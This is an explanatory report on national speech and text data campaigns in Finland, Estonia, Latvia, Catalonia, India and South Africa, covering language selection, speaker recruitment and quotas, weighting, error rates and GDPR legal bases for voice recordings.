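# Consent, Donation and Representation in National Language Data Campaigns

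## What national language data campaigns are and how their data reaches a model

A national language data campaign is a publicised effort to collect speech or text in a language from many people, so that software will work in that language. The organiser, which may be a ministry, broadcaster, university, foundation or community organisation, runs the campaign and is responsible for the data. Contributors give speech, text, transcripts or judgements, with or without pay. They are usually a small part of the language community, meaning everyone who speaks the language and regards it as theirs. Most of the campaigns described here collect data for speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text. Some also collect it for speech synthesis (TTS), which turns text into speech and can imitate a recorded person's voice, or for the language models behind chatbots.

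### Why campaigns exist

A speech recogniser learns mainly from recordings paired with transcripts, and for most languages few such pairs are open to the public. Asonitis, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) report in *WorldSpeech* that the version they examined of Common Voice, a volunteer platform started by Mozilla, had 134 languages, but only 45 of these reached 50 hours and only eight reached 1,000. Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) lists 3,766 hours of English from 99,724 speakers for March 2026. Mozilla Data Collective also lists 67 hours of Estonian from 1,067 speakers. The non-profit CLEAR Global estimates, in its playbook *Collecting voice data for low-resource languages*, that around four billion people lack voice technology because their languages lack the data.

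Technology companies have extended language coverage without national campaigns. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, describe a speech recognition system from Meta that covers more than 1,600 of the world's 7,000 or so languages, including over 500 that no earlier recogniser had covered. A speaker can add another language with a handful of paired samples of speech and text, though the result is less accurate than a fully trained system. The public collections with the most languages consist largely of Bible readings, with a narrow range of subjects, styles and speakers. Keren and colleagues explain that researchers seldom collect better data because the work is expensive, the resulting datasets are small, and the gains barely show on the field's standard benchmarks.

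Speech recordings often already exist, but without permission to share them openly. Latvian has about 1.5 million native speakers and, as Darģis, Znotiņš and colleagues (2024) report in *BalsuTalka.lv*, several speech collections of 100 hours or more. A few institutions and companies had trained competitive speech recognisers on these collections, but copyright and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) kept nearly all of the material closed. At the start of 2023 the largest open Latvian dataset held 18 hours. Several Latvian institutions therefore asked the public for new recordings, on open terms from the outset, and by March 2024 the open dataset held 277 hours from 5,712 speakers.

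Finland had a similar problem. Moisio, Porjazovski and colleagues (2022) report in *Lahjoita puhetta* that only about 40 hours of transcribed spontaneous Finnish were available for non-commercial research before the national campaign. Data protection law barred commercial developers from using large collections of colloquial speech from the 1960s and 1970s. Lindén, Jauhiainen and colleagues (2022), who helped to organise the campaign, add in *Donate Speech* that renegotiating rights after a collection is complete is often not feasible.

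Recordings from parliaments and broadcasters are a serious alternative to speech donated by volunteers. Asonitis and colleagues matched official transcripts, news broadcasts and audiobooks to their audio and obtained 65,000 hours in 76 languages. Further training on this material cut a speech recogniser's word errors by an average of 60.8% across 21 languages. But many governments restrict access to recordings or publish no transcripts, and the speech is mostly formal. The Finnish Parliament corpus has over 3,000 hours of speech, but members read many of their speeches from notes. In conversation, Finns shorten words, run them together and use forms absent from standard written Finnish. The main value of a campaign is that it collects this everyday speech on terms that allow reuse.

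### Who runs them

India runs language data collection as an ongoing government mission. *Multilingual Access Boost in Public Procurement via BHASHINI* (2026), from the news agency IANS, describes Bhashini as the national language "Digital Public Infrastructure", a shared platform for translation and voice services in 22 official languages. The division that runs it is part of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, according to Odisha Diary's *BHASHINI Showcases Multilingual AI Applications for Healthcare at Global Digital Health Summit* (2026). The public contributes through its BhashaDaan site, whose name means roughly "language donation". Visitors choose among Bolo, Likho, Suno and Dekho India (speak, write, listen and look), then either donate material or check what others have donated, and earn a badge (BHASHINI, *What is BhashaDaan?*).

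Bhashini also collects data offline. Its chief executive, Amitabh Nag, recalled in December 2026 that some languages had no digital data, so people went into the field, talked about pictures and translated what they had said (Prokerala, *Data key to take language AI to every citizen*, 2026). State governments now run their own campaigns with Bhashini, such as Goa's for Konkani, some paid and some unpaid. Nag described a cycle in which Bhashini gathers data for a particular service, tunes a model and asks for more data once people see the benefit.

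In Estonia, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications and the State Information System Agency organise "Donate Your Speech", which they announced in September 2022 with a target of 4,000 hours of speech. GovInsider's *Estonia crowdsources speech data for the preservation of the Estonian language* links the campaign to a national strategy for keeping Estonian the main language in every sphere of life. By April 2023 the campaign had collected over 100 hours, according to the OECD's *Estonians Donate a Speech*, a guest article from the Estonian side.

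In Finland, the public broadcaster Yle designed and advertised the "Donate Speech" campaign, a state development company paid for the collection software, and the University of Helsinki coordinates the Language Bank, which distributes the recordings. The campaign aimed for 10,000 hours of speech and collected more than 3,000, according to the Language Bank of Finland's *Donate Speech (Lahjoita puhetta)*. Other counts range from 3,600 hours in the 2021 release to over 4,000 in the organisers' own chapter.

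Several national campaigns have run on Common Voice, a Mozilla platform that opened for English in 2017 and for any language in 2018. Volunteers supply the sentences, record them and do the checking. The first release held 1,368 hours in 19 languages, according to *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (2025), and the December 2025 release held 38,932 hours in 289 languages, according to Mozilla's *Release live* (2025). The Latvian organisers used Mozilla's own installation so that their data would be in a collection that developers everywhere already knew, and they advertised it through a Latvian website with a Latvian name. Iceland's organisers hosted an adapted copy, so their recordings stayed outside the shared dataset.

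Te Hiku Media, a Māori tribal broadcaster and charity in New Zealand, gathered over 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days (Mahelona and Jones, 2020, *Indigenous ASR*) and kept the work under community control.

| Campaign or platform | Organiser | Period | Target | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BhashaDaan, India | State mission | Running in 2026 | Open repository in many Indian languages | Over 350 language models across Bhashini | BHASHINI; Prokerala |
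| Donate Your Speech, Estonia | Ministry and state agency | From 2022 | 4,000 hours | Over 100 hours by April 2023 | GovInsider; OECD |
| Donate Speech, Finland | Broadcaster, universities, state company | 2020–2024 | 10,000 hours | About 3,600 hours in the 2021 release | Language Bank of Finland; Moisio and colleagues |
| BalsuTalka, Latvia | Research institutes and an open-technology association | From 2023 | 100 hours | 277 hours by March 2024 | Darģis and colleagues |
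| Common Voice | Mozilla, with volunteers | From 2017 | Open-ended | 38,932 hours by December 2025 | Mozilla |
| Te Hiku Media, New Zealand | Community broadcaster | By 2020 | – | Over 300 hours in ten days | Mahelona and Jones |

### From a recording to a trained model

*Common Voice* (Ardila, Branson and colleagues, 2019) describes how the platform of the same name collects read speech. A contributor reads a sentence on a screen aloud and uploads the clip. The platform stores the audio with the sentence, a code for the speaker and, if the speaker offers them, age, gender and accent. Because the transcript exists before anyone speaks, other volunteers need only listen and vote on whether the voice matches the text. Two votes in favour make the clip valid, two against make it invalid, and at most three people hear it. Validation tends to lag behind recording, and in June 2026 Mozilla reported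 that about a quarter of the read audio still awaited validation.

Spontaneous speech takes more work to prepare than read speech because someone has to transcribe it. Lindén and colleagues had rejected Common Voice for Finland because people who read aloud drift towards the standard language. Finnish contributors instead saw a video, a picture or a short text, pressed a button and talked. Moisio and colleagues trimmed the silences and sent a random selection of recordings to transcription companies, whose staff wrote down everything audible, including false starts and coughs. The researchers then ran an existing speech recogniser over the same audio and checked the files where its output differed most from the human transcript. From roughly 100,000 transcribed recordings, they discarded 512 with empty transcripts and 392 with extreme mismatches. About 1,600 of the 3,600 hours were transcribed.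 According to the Mozilla Foundation, Common Voice has since added a spontaneous branch in which one volunteer answers a question aloud, another transcribes the answer and a third checks the text.

The data is then divided into training, development and test sets. The model learns from the training set, while its developers use the development set to compare versions along the way and keep the test set for the final measurement. No speaker may appear in more than one set, because testing the model on voices from its training data would inflate its score. The Finnish test set contains 10.4 hours of speech from 103 speakers. Common Voice also removes repeated readings of the same sentence from its official sets, which can exclude most of the recordings. The official Pashto sets contain 19.91% of the validated clips, according to *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026), and the default division for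 Latvian left 18 hours of training data, compared with 167 from the full pool. Developers who want to use the rest build their own training sets.

Training often starts from a model that has already learned the general sound of speech from large amounts of untranscribed audio. Developers then continue training it on the campaign's recordings and their transcripts, a step known as fine-tuning. The model predicts the letters for each clip, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the letters in the transcript more probable. Recordings without transcripts also help. Moisio and colleagues used a recogniser trained on 100 hours of transcribed speech to produce rough transcripts for nearly 1,600 more hours. A new recogniser trained on all of this speech made fewer errors, though human transcripts for the same amount of speech helped much more.

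### Word error rate

The usual measure of the result is the word error rate (WER), which compares the recogniser's output with a correct transcript:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words and N the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a speaker says "the last ferry leaves at nine tonight" and the recogniser writes "the ferry leaves at nine to night". It has deleted "last", which counts as one error and might make somebody miss the ferry. It has also split "tonight" in two, which is harmless but counts as two errors, a substitution and an insertion. Three errors over seven words give a WER of 43%.

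Character error rate uses the same calculation for letters and spaces. The ferry sentence has 37 characters; the recogniser dropped five and added one, so the rate is 6/37, or 16%. Ardila and colleagues prefer this measure for languages such as Mandarin, which does not put spaces between words, and Turkish, which expresses a lot of grammar in a single word. Finnish does too, so one wrong ending can make an error of a word that English would express in several. A Finnish WER therefore looks worse than an English one for comparable performance. Colloquial Finnish also has no fixed written form, which adds to the problem. When Moisio and colleagues gave four transcription companies the same hour of audio, their transcripts differed from one another by 13.6% to 20.5% of words.

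By comparison, the Finnish recognisers did well. One trained on the campaign's 1,600 transcribed hours reached a WER of 24.0% on the test set. Another, first trained on 100,000 hours of untranscribed European Parliament recordings, reached the same WER with only 100 campaign hours. This weakens the case for collecting thousands of hours merely to obtain a working recogniser. The team's computers were too slow to test how much further the second model would improve with the full campaign set.

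A low error rate on a campaign's own sentences is weak evidence of how well a model will recognise radio speech, let alone casual conversation. Darģis and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, on the Latvian campaign's read sentences, and its WER on held-back campaign clips fell from 27.3% to 5.9%. On broadcast speech, the same training raised its WER from 37.9% to 46.0%. A different starting model did better, reaching 25.6% on broadcasts after 167 hours of campaign data, but 42 hours of broadcast recordings brought it to 23.8%. The same caution applies to Estonia's stated aim of raising accuracy on spontaneous speech from 85% to 91%, which means a fall in WER from 15% to 9% if the figures count words.

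Speech synthesis needs different data from speech recognition. Interoperable Europe's *Preserving the Estonian language with open source* (2023) explains that a system that produces speech can keep to a single pronunciation, while a recogniser has to deal with accents, dialects and unclear speech. A recognition campaign therefore collects a little speech from many people, while a synthesis campaign may collect a great deal from one person. That person has more at stake, since the product may sound like them.

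### What happens to a written sentence

Some of the sentences a campaign collects are prompts for volunteers to read aloud. On Common Voice, a volunteer submits a sentence, automatic checks screen it for length, foreign letters and numerals, and two out of three reviewers must approve it. A language opens for recording once it has 5,000 sentences and a translated website. A campaign can run short of sentences before it runs short of speakers. In the Latvian release of September 2023, an average of nine people had read each sentence, and a model trained on at most three readings per sentence did about as well on broadcasts as a model trained on all of them. The organisers responded by adding longer and more varied sentences, from recipes to pandemic diaries.

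Other text goes directly into language models, programs that learn which words are likely to follow which. The Estonian Language Institute collects written Estonian across genres and periods, processes it and shares the result. Aedmaa and Uiboaed (2025) report in *Advancing Language Resources* that it has collected 8.03 billion of a planned 15 billion words, partly for building large language models. Such text also improves speech recognisers. A language model trained on about 84 million words lowered the WER of the Finnish recogniser trained on 100 campaign hours from 24.0% to 21.8%. For chatbots, organisers may also ask people to write instructions with good answers, or to give preference judgements, choosing between two answers so that developers can train the model towards the preferred kind.

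### The decisions an organiser takes

An organiser has to make many of the campaign's decisions before the first recording arrives. It chooses the languages and dialects, then the speakers, perhaps with a minimum share for each age group or region. It needs a legal basis for holding people's voice recordings, which may be consent or another ground, and a way to explain that basis to them. It also decides whether speakers will read sentences or answer questions. Reading gives cheap transcripts in fairly standard language, while answering gives everyday speech but adds the cost of transcription. If the campaign wants text or judgements, someone must decide what counts as good writing or a good answer.

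Testing comes next, and someone must choose whose speech the test set contains. Then the organiser releases the data, perhaps under CC0, the licence Common Voice uses to give up all the rights it can, or under controlled access as in Finland, where companies pay a handling fee. Contributors may later ask to have their recordings removed, as Estonia's organisers said they could. Someone also has to decide whether to allow uses that nobody foresaw. Contributors and their language community may expect something in return, such as a badge, a wage, a working service or a say in those decisions.

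All of these decisions raise the questions of whose speech and norms reach the model and what contributors agreed to and received.

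## Choosing the languages and the speakers

A campaign's list of languages determines who may contribute, so it can exclude whole communities before recording begins. Among speakers of the listed languages, the recruitment method then affects whose voices the campaign records.

### Which languages make the list

India's Bhashini mission works in the 22 scheduled languages, which are those listed in the Eighth Schedule to the Constitution. AI4Bharat, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, became the mission's data manager and set out its plans in *Building an Open Data Infrastructure for Indian Languages* (2022), which argues that public infrastructure should cover at least these 22 because technology companies may have no commercial interest in many languages. Using the constitutional list also means that the organisers do not have to decide what counts as a language.

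The 2011 census recorded 121 languages, of which 22 are scheduled. According to the Census of India's *Language* (2018), 96.71% of the population has a scheduled language as its mother tongue, so restricting a campaign to those languages leaves out the mother tongues of about 40 million people. The percentage also depends on how officials grouped the answers. Census workers wrote down whatever name each person gave for their mother tongue, which produced 19,569 names. Officials reduced these to 1,369 mother tongues, set aside another 1,474 names as unclassified, and sorted the mother tongues into languages. The census counts 528 million people as speakers of Hindi, but only 322 million of them called their mother tongue Hindi. The other 206 million gave another name, including 51 million who said Bhojpuri, 16 million who said Chhattisgarhi and 13 million who said Magahi. A programme can therefore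 count Hindi as covered without recording any of these other mother tongues.

The number of speakers does not explain which languages are on the schedule. Sanskrit is on it with 24,821 speakers, while Bhili, with 10.4 million, is not. Ten of the 99 unscheduled languages have more than a million speakers each. AI4Bharat put the number at 27, but most of those are varieties that the census groups under Hindi.

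The list also shapes what the government reports. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked about AI tools and open datasets for the languages of Assam, naming Bishnupriya Manipuri, an unscheduled language with about 80,000 speakers in the census. The reply from India's Ministry of Education, *AI Language Assamese and Other Languages* (2026), described work on the 22 scheduled languages and listed the resources for Assamese, but did not mention Bishnupriya Manipuri.

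Another Indian project, Vaani, started from places instead of a list of languages. The Indian Institute of Science and the technology park ARTPARK run it, and researchers from Google DeepMind co-wrote its dataset paper. *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team picked districts to cover as many census languages as possible, collected about 200 hours of speech in most districts, and encouraged people to speak as they do at home. The dataset contains 31,255 hours of speech in 105 languages from 165 districts. No earlier open collection of Indian speech had covered more than 23 languages.

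The figure of 105 is not comparable with the census figure of 121. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026), which presents a speech model trained on the Vaani recordings, names all 105, and more than 20 of them are varieties that the census counts as Hindi. Collecting by district also leaves the hours per language very uneven. The transcribed speech includes 594 hours of Hindi, 32 hours of Chakma, which has about 230,000 speakers in India, and only 24 hours of Bhojpuri. Part of the reason may be that some speakers in Bihar called their home language Hindi, or switched to Hindi for the recording. Bhojpuri, Magahi and Maithili are widespread in Bihar, yet the state supplied 130 of the 329 hours of transcribed Hindi that the team used to compare states.

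In the same comparison, a recogniser trained on the Hindi of one state did better in nearby states than in distant ones, so a single entry for Hindi hides differences large enough to cause errors. Pulikodan and colleagues acknowledge that most of their data comes from a few majority languages. Project Vaani's *Capturing the language landscape for an inclusive digital India* sets out the full plan to collect over 150,000 hours of speech from about a million people in all 773 of India's districts. The project had reached about a fifth of those hours and a sixth of those speakers.

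Appearing in a dataset is also a weaker form of inclusion when the recordings are not transcribed. The team transcribed only 2,043 of Vaani's 31,255 hours, so developers can use most of the audio only with training methods that need no human transcripts.

Finland's organisers intended to cover every language spoken in the country. Lindén and colleagues explain that the organisers began with Finnish because it is the most widely spoken and the collection software handled one language at a time. The roughly 4,000 hours of speech reported in 2022 are in Finnish. Donations per head were broadly similar across regions, except in a couple where they were lower. The organisers think this is because more people there speak Swedish or Saami.

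### Funders and their lists

Outside Europe and India, the choice of languages often depends on foreign funders. Devex has reported on a coalition, including the Gates Foundation and donors from Germany, the United Kingdom and Canada, that aims to get African languages into AI models. The Gates Foundation also paid for much of African Next Voices, a set of speech collections with teams in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Mali.

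On 21 September 2026 a much larger group announced a shared target. According to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), 60 signatories want an estimated 3.4 billion people, whose languages today's AI models represent poorly, to be able to use AI in their own language and voice within five years. The signatories include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, as well as Bhashini, AI4Bharat, the African research network Masakhane, Mozilla Data Collective and Senegal's digital ministry. They undertake to work in four areas:

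- building shared data infrastructure under open licences
- measuring progress with assessments and benchmarks
- turning data into models and applications that any developer can use
- reaching people safely, with protection for privacy, consent and data sovereignty, meaning a community's authority over its own data

The announcement names no languages. Each signatory contributes its own resources, and the coalition will work out its structure and governance over the following year. For now, the lists of languages will come from individual projects, such as Senegal's 2026 collection in Wolof, Pulaar and Serer.

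A target set in numbers of people favours large languages. Bhojpuri speakers would add 51 million to the total, more than the speakers of all 99 unscheduled Indian languages together. But they count towards the 3.4 billion only if the coalition decides that a model that handles Hindi does not already serve them. Such a target gives little reason to support a small language, however badly its speakers need the service. The coalition could correct for this by also reporting, in its promised benchmarks, how many languages its tools support and how well.

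### Open calls

Most European campaigns advertise widely and accept whoever comes. Finland's organisers calculated that reaching their target in half a year would take 600,000 people giving one minute each, or 120,000 people giving five. About 25,000 people took part, roughly a fifth of the lower figure, and they gave almost ten minutes each.

The published totals for Finland differ, probably because they come from different dates and methods. Lindén and colleagues counted 3,500 hours after the first six months, and donations continued slowly after that. The Language Bank's lower figure is a minimum, consistent with all the other counts.

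The launch on national television in June 2020 brought the most donors. Contributions then slowed until December, when a push for dialects on regional radio brought in the last tenth of the speech within a week around Christmas. The broadcaster's advertising welcomed every kind of Finnish, including learners' Finnish, but donors had to understand a privacy notice and instructions in Finnish, and 95% of them were native speakers. More than 70% were women, and about 62% had a higher education, a larger share than in the population. Women aged 21 to 30 gave the most speech. People between 20 and 60 made about three quarters of the donations, and the organisers said they should seek out teenagers and people in their seventies next time.

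These percentages are estimates. They cover only donors who answered the background questions, some donors gave conflicting answers, and the system that tracked usage missed about a tenth of events.

When the Catalan government launched a six-month campaign in February 2022, volunteers had already recorded about 1,000 hours of Catalan on Common Voice. *Becoming a High-Resource Language in Speech* (Armentano-Oller, Marimon and Villegas, 2024) describes television and radio advertisements, a van with two recording booths that toured events, and fixed booths at large gatherings. Language advocacy groups helped, and the Balearic government joined in to reach speakers on the islands. The first week produced about 400 hours and crashed Mozilla's servers. By January 2024 Catalan had 3,500 recorded hours, more than English, from more than 35,000 people.

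During the campaign, women's share of recordings whose speakers stated a gender rose from 22.9% to 35.2%, though it later began to fall again. The balance of accents changed little. The share of recordings in the central accent, spoken in the most populous area, fell from 88% to 84%. Recordings in the Balearic accent more than quadrupled but still made up only 2% of the total. People in their sixties were already the largest age group, and their contribution grew further. Children were largely missing because Common Voice requires parental consent and supervision for anyone under 19. The organisers could not find out how to establish either in a classroom, so they ran no school campaigns.

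The team also had trouble telling which speakers were missing. During the campaign the share of recordings with any background information fell from 82% to 55%, and it had recovered only to 70% by early 2024. In the month the campaign began, Common Voice replaced its fixed menu of Catalan accents with a box where speakers could describe their own. This suited people whose accent had not been on the menu, but the team had to sort the descriptions into categories before counting them. Since May 2023 the site has offered both the menu and the box.

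In Latvia, Darģis and colleagues launched their campaign on a national holiday, 4 May 2023. They named it BalsuTalka, after the *talka*, a traditional Baltic day of communal work. They counted how many visitors to the campaign's website clicked through to record or check speech. The first week, with national television and radio coverage, produced 3,100 clicks. A drive at the Song and Dance Festival, which has more than 40,000 participants, did less well than they had hoped because everyone was busy with the festival. An appeal on the country's most popular online dictionary worked best, with over 16,000 clicks in three months.

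The number of clicks overstates how many people took part. The website sent more than 27,000 visitors on to Common Voice, but the dataset of March 2024 has 5,712 speakers. Some visitors only checked other people's recordings, and others did nothing. The organisers chose the dictionary because its users were likely to care about language. Such people are more likely to volunteer, but they are unlikely to be a cross-section of Latvians.

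The main campaign also did not cover Latgalian, which is spoken in the east of the country. The organisers describe it as an endangered historic variant of Latvian, and it has about 150,000 speakers. It needed its own translated website, sentences and appeal. By March 2024, 250 people had recorded 24 hours of speech. About one Latgalian speaker in 600 had taken part, compared with one in 260 for Latvian.

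Campaigns for small languages can recruit a much larger share of speakers than this. Iceland's campaign drew about 20,000 speakers over two years, roughly one for every 15 of the language's around 300,000 native speakers. Finland's drew about one for every 230.

India's BhashaDaan is also an open call, and its turnout is small for the size of the country. Bhashini's *Bhasha Daan* page gives four figures under the Hindi heading for "total participants", most probably one for each of the site's tasks: 7,795 for Suno (listening), 7,081 for Bolo (speaking), 4,132 for Likho (writing) and 3,153 for Dekho (looking).

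One person can do several tasks, so the number of different people could be anywhere from 7,795 to 22,161. Even the figure for Bolo India includes people who only checked recordings. Judging by the counter, BhashaDaan seems to have attracted about as many speakers from all of India as BalsuTalka did from Latvia.

Progress was slow early on too. A government factsheet, the Press Information Bureau's *BHASHINI* (2022), put Bolo India at 17.1% of its target and Suno India at 31.3%. It also said citizens could contribute anonymously, which removes one reason not to take part but makes it hard to know who did. The figure in *Over 10,000 contributors onboarded on Bhashini Samudaye*, from NeGD, the government's e-governance division, is for a different platform that also signs up start-ups and research institutions.

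### Quotas and screening

AI4Bharat's own collection, IndicVoices, does not wait for volunteers. Javed, Nawale and colleagues (2024), in *INDICVOICES*, set speaker quotas for each of the 22 scheduled languages:

- at least 15% of speakers from each of four age bands: 18–30, 30–45, 45–60 and over 60
- at least 15% from each of four levels of education: no schooling, high school, graduate and postgraduate
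- at least 10% from each of three groups by work: blue-collar, white-collar and unemployed
- a balance of men and women, with efforts to include speakers of other genders
- speakers from at least 60–80% of the districts where the language is the main one

Javed and colleagues set the minimums to add up to less than 100% because some groups are scarce in some places, such as postgraduates in rural districts. The age rule, for example, reserves 60% of the places and leaves 40% open to anyone.

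Filling the quotas took a large organisation. IndicVoices involved 1,893 people, from local recruiters to transcribers. In each district the team hired one or two well-connected residents to find participants and five to seven coordinators to sit with them. About half the coordinators were women, so that female participants would feel comfortable. Coordinators visited people who could not or would not travel. Participants who could speak a language but not read it got no reading tasks.

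Commercial agencies could find speakers of Hindi, Tamil or Telugu. But the agencies often had no local presence where people speak Dogri, Manipuri or Santali, so AI4Bharat turned to language foundations, universities and independent social workers. Agencies handled ten of the 22 languages. Even in Madurai, a large city in Tamil Nadu where AI4Bharat ran its first pilot, recruiting willing participants was unexpectedly hard, partly because people did not trust the project.

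The 2024 paper reports 7,348 hours from 16,237 speakers in 145 districts. By December 2025, AIKosh, the government's dataset portal, listed *IndicVoices* at 23,700 hours from 51,000 speakers in more than 400 districts. The team originally aimed for 408.

Vaani also requires at least 800 speakers per district, balanced by gender and spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 70. Coordinators check identity documents to confirm that each person is a native resident of the area. Each speaker may contribute at most 15 minutes, so collecting the typical 200 hours from a district takes at least 800 people. IndicVoices asks every participant for at least 20 minutes. For the same number of hours, Vaani's limit brings in more speakers, while the IndicVoices minimum lowers the cost per hour of finding and visiting them.

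Quotas also have weaknesses. A minimum of 15% ensures that people with no schooling and people with postgraduate degrees both appear, but it does not make the sample resemble the population, in which postgraduates are much rarer. Recruiters can fill a quota for women over 60 with neighbours and relatives, who may speak alike. Quotas apply only to the languages on a campaign's list, so even a well-designed sample of Hindi speakers does not represent speakers of Bhili.

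Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025) collected *Swivuriso*, a South African dataset of about 3,000 hours of speech, without setting minimums for each group of speakers. It covers isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sesotho, Setswana, Xitsonga, Tshivenda and isiNdebele. They chose these seven languages to reflect the country's linguistic diversity across regions, although two older public datasets had each covered ten South African languages. They recruited speakers through online advertising, community outreach and universities. Applicants recorded a short sample so that reviewers could judge their command of the language and, to prevent fraud, proved their identity with a document and a facial check. Successful applicants recorded mostly at home, once their equipment and surroundings had passed a noise test.

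The resulting sample is young. Across the seven languages, speakers aged 18 to 29 account for 66% of the clips and speakers over 60 for 0.4%. Sesotho and Setswana have no speakers over 60, and isiNdebele has none over 50. This is a drawback for a dataset that has healthcare as one of its main subjects, since older people are among the most likely to use health services. Online advertising, university partners and the need for a quiet room with suitable equipment plausibly favoured younger speakers. Women supplied 62% of the clips overall and 79% in isiNdebele.

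The number of speakers recorded also varies widely between languages. At least 480 people recorded each of isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sesotho and Setswana, for about an hour apiece, as planned. The 500 hours of Xitsonga come from only 198 people, and the 250 hours each of Tshivenda and isiNdebele come from 104 people per language, so these speakers recorded around two and a half hours each. The public test sets for Tshivenda and isiNdebele have five speakers each, too few to show how well a recogniser works for different kinds of speaker.

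| Dataset | Recruitment | Speakers | Hours | Minutes per speaker | Under-represented or missing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donate Speech, Finland | Open call | Over 25,000 | About 4,000 | 10 | Men, teenagers, people over 70 | Lindén and colleagues |
| Common Voice, Catalan | Open call | Over 35,000 | 3,500 | 6 | Women, children, Balearic accent | Armentano-Oller and colleagues |
| Common Voice, Latvian | Open call | 5,712 | 277 | 3 | Latgalian speakers, until their own campaign | Darģis and colleagues |
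| IndicVoices, India | Quotas | 51,000 | 23,700 | 28 | Unscheduled languages, under-18s | AIKosh |
| Vaani, India | Rules for each district | 158,441 | 31,255 | 12 | About four fifths of districts, under-20s, over-70s | Pulikodan and colleagues |
| Swivuriso, South Africa | Screened applicants | About 2,350 | About 3,000 | 77 | People over 50 | Marivate and colleagues |

### What weighting can repair

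An organiser with a lopsided sample can give each recording from an under-represented group more weight. If women are 70% of the speakers and half of the population, each woman counts for less than one speaker and each man for more. This removes the imbalance from an average, such as a recogniser's average error rate, but it makes the average less certain because the result now leans on fewer people. Survey statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the size of a perfectly balanced sample that would give an equally precise average:

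effective size = n / Σ(p · w²)

Here n is the number of speakers, p is a group's share of the sample, w is the group's weight (its share of the population divided by p), and Σ means the sum over all groups. The formula squares the weights because a person with a weight of 2 adds four times as much random variation to the average as a person with a weight of 1. It assumes that people in different groups vary about equally.

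Take a sample that is 70% women, roughly the Finnish proportion:

- Women have a weight of 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71, and 0.7 × 0.71² = 0.36.
- Men have a weight of 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67, and 0.3 × 1.67² = 0.83.
- The sum is 1.19, and 1 / 1.19 = 0.84.

The sample of 25,000 speakers is as good as a balanced sample of about 21,000, or 84% of its size, which is a modest loss. By the same calculation, raising the share of women's recordings from 22.9% to 35.2% increased the Catalan collection's effective size from 71% to 91% of its actual size, if each recording is treated as a separate speaker.

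Weighting reduces the effective sample size sharply when a group is nearly absent from the sample. Suppose that speakers of some dialect are 20% of the population but 2% of the sample. Each of them gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.02 = 10, and everyone else gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.98 = 0.82. The dialect speakers contribute 0.02 × 10² = 2 to the mean squared weight and everyone else contributes 0.65, so the effective size is n / 2.65, or 38% of n. A campaign with 25,000 speakers would have an effective size of about 9,400, and 500 of its speakers would represent a fifth of the country.

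Recruiting underrepresented speakers raises the effective size far more than recruiting more of everyone. If the organiser in this example finds 2,000 more people who speak the dialect, the effective size rises from 9,400 to about 23,700. Another 2,000 people in the old proportions would raise it only to about 10,200. This is the reason for efforts such as Finland's late push on regional radio.

Quotas also limit how much an uneven sample can reduce the effective sample size. If each of the four IndicVoices age bands were a quarter of the population, the most uneven sample that the 15% rule permits would have 15% in three bands and 55% in the fourth, and its effective size would be 73% of n.

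The losses are larger than the formula suggests if an organiser counts recordings instead of people. A hundred clips from one speaker share a voice, a microphone and a set of habits, so a developer learns much less from them than from single clips by a hundred speakers. The 500 hours of Xitsonga in Swivuriso are better treated as a sample of 198 speakers. Weighting also requires knowing who belongs to which group and how large each group is. Thirty per cent of Catalan recordings have no background information, and an organiser who accepts the categories of a census that files Bhojpuri under Hindi has no figure for Bhojpuri speakers.

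Developers can apply the same idea in training, by repeating clips from a scarce group or making errors on them count for more. The formula does not predict how much this will help, because it describes averages and not what a model learns. But weighting has the same basic limit in training, since it only gives more influence to speech that a campaign already has. If 50 people represent a dialect, a model trained on heavily weighted clips may learn the peculiarities of those 50 people, and it still gets no example of a word or pronunciation that none of them used. If nobody represents the dialect, then p is zero and there is nothing to weight. For example, no calculation on the Swivuriso recordings can show how a 70-year-old speaker of Sesotho sounds.

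## Obtaining permission

Once an organiser has found speakers, it has to settle questions of copyright and data protection. Speakers may hold copyright or related rights in their recordings, so the organiser needs a licence or a transfer of rights before copying and sharing them. If the recordings are also personal data, the organiser needs a legal basis, meaning a ground on which data protection law allows it to use them. A public licence such as CC0 deals with copyright but does not supply a legal basis.

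### Why a voice recording is usually personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. Lindén and colleagues explain that speech can meet this definition in several ways. Background details stored with a recording may help identify the speaker. Other people may recognise the voice, especially if they know something else about the speaker. People also reveal things as they talk, such as what they did with friends last weekend, so the data includes information about friends who were never asked for permission.

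Donors may be identifiable even when their names are left out. The Finnish system kept no names, but it asked donors about their age group, gender, dialect, home county, education and profession. Lindén and colleagues warn that such answers could fit only a handful of people, for instance men of one age group in a small area with a particular dialect. If a language is very small, the language alone may be enough to identify a speaker. Rashid (2026) reports in *Oral to Web* that Rengmitcha, in south-eastern Bangladesh, has about six speakers left. Neighbours could probably identify the speaker in any recording of it.

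Reading a sentence aloud reveals less about speakers than talking freely, because they do not choose the words. But the voice is still recognisable, and software can compare it with other recordings of the same person.

### Finland's choice of legitimate interest

The GDPR offers six legal bases, and the Finnish organisers rejected five of them:

- Legal obligation and vital interest did not apply, since no law required the collection and nobody's life depended on it.
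- A contract is a legal basis only if the organiser needs the data to fulfil a contract with the person, and donors had no such contract.
- Public interest could have covered scientific research, but the organisers also wanted companies to use the speech in products.
- Consent was possible in principle, but it must be specific and donors could have withdrawn it at any time. The organisers considered this impractical.

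That left legitimate interest, which needs no consent but requires the organiser to weigh its own interest against the person's rights. The organisers defined the purpose as "development and research of applications and services that understand and produce speech", plus related language research and teaching. They admitted that some vagueness was hard to avoid because nobody could list every future product.

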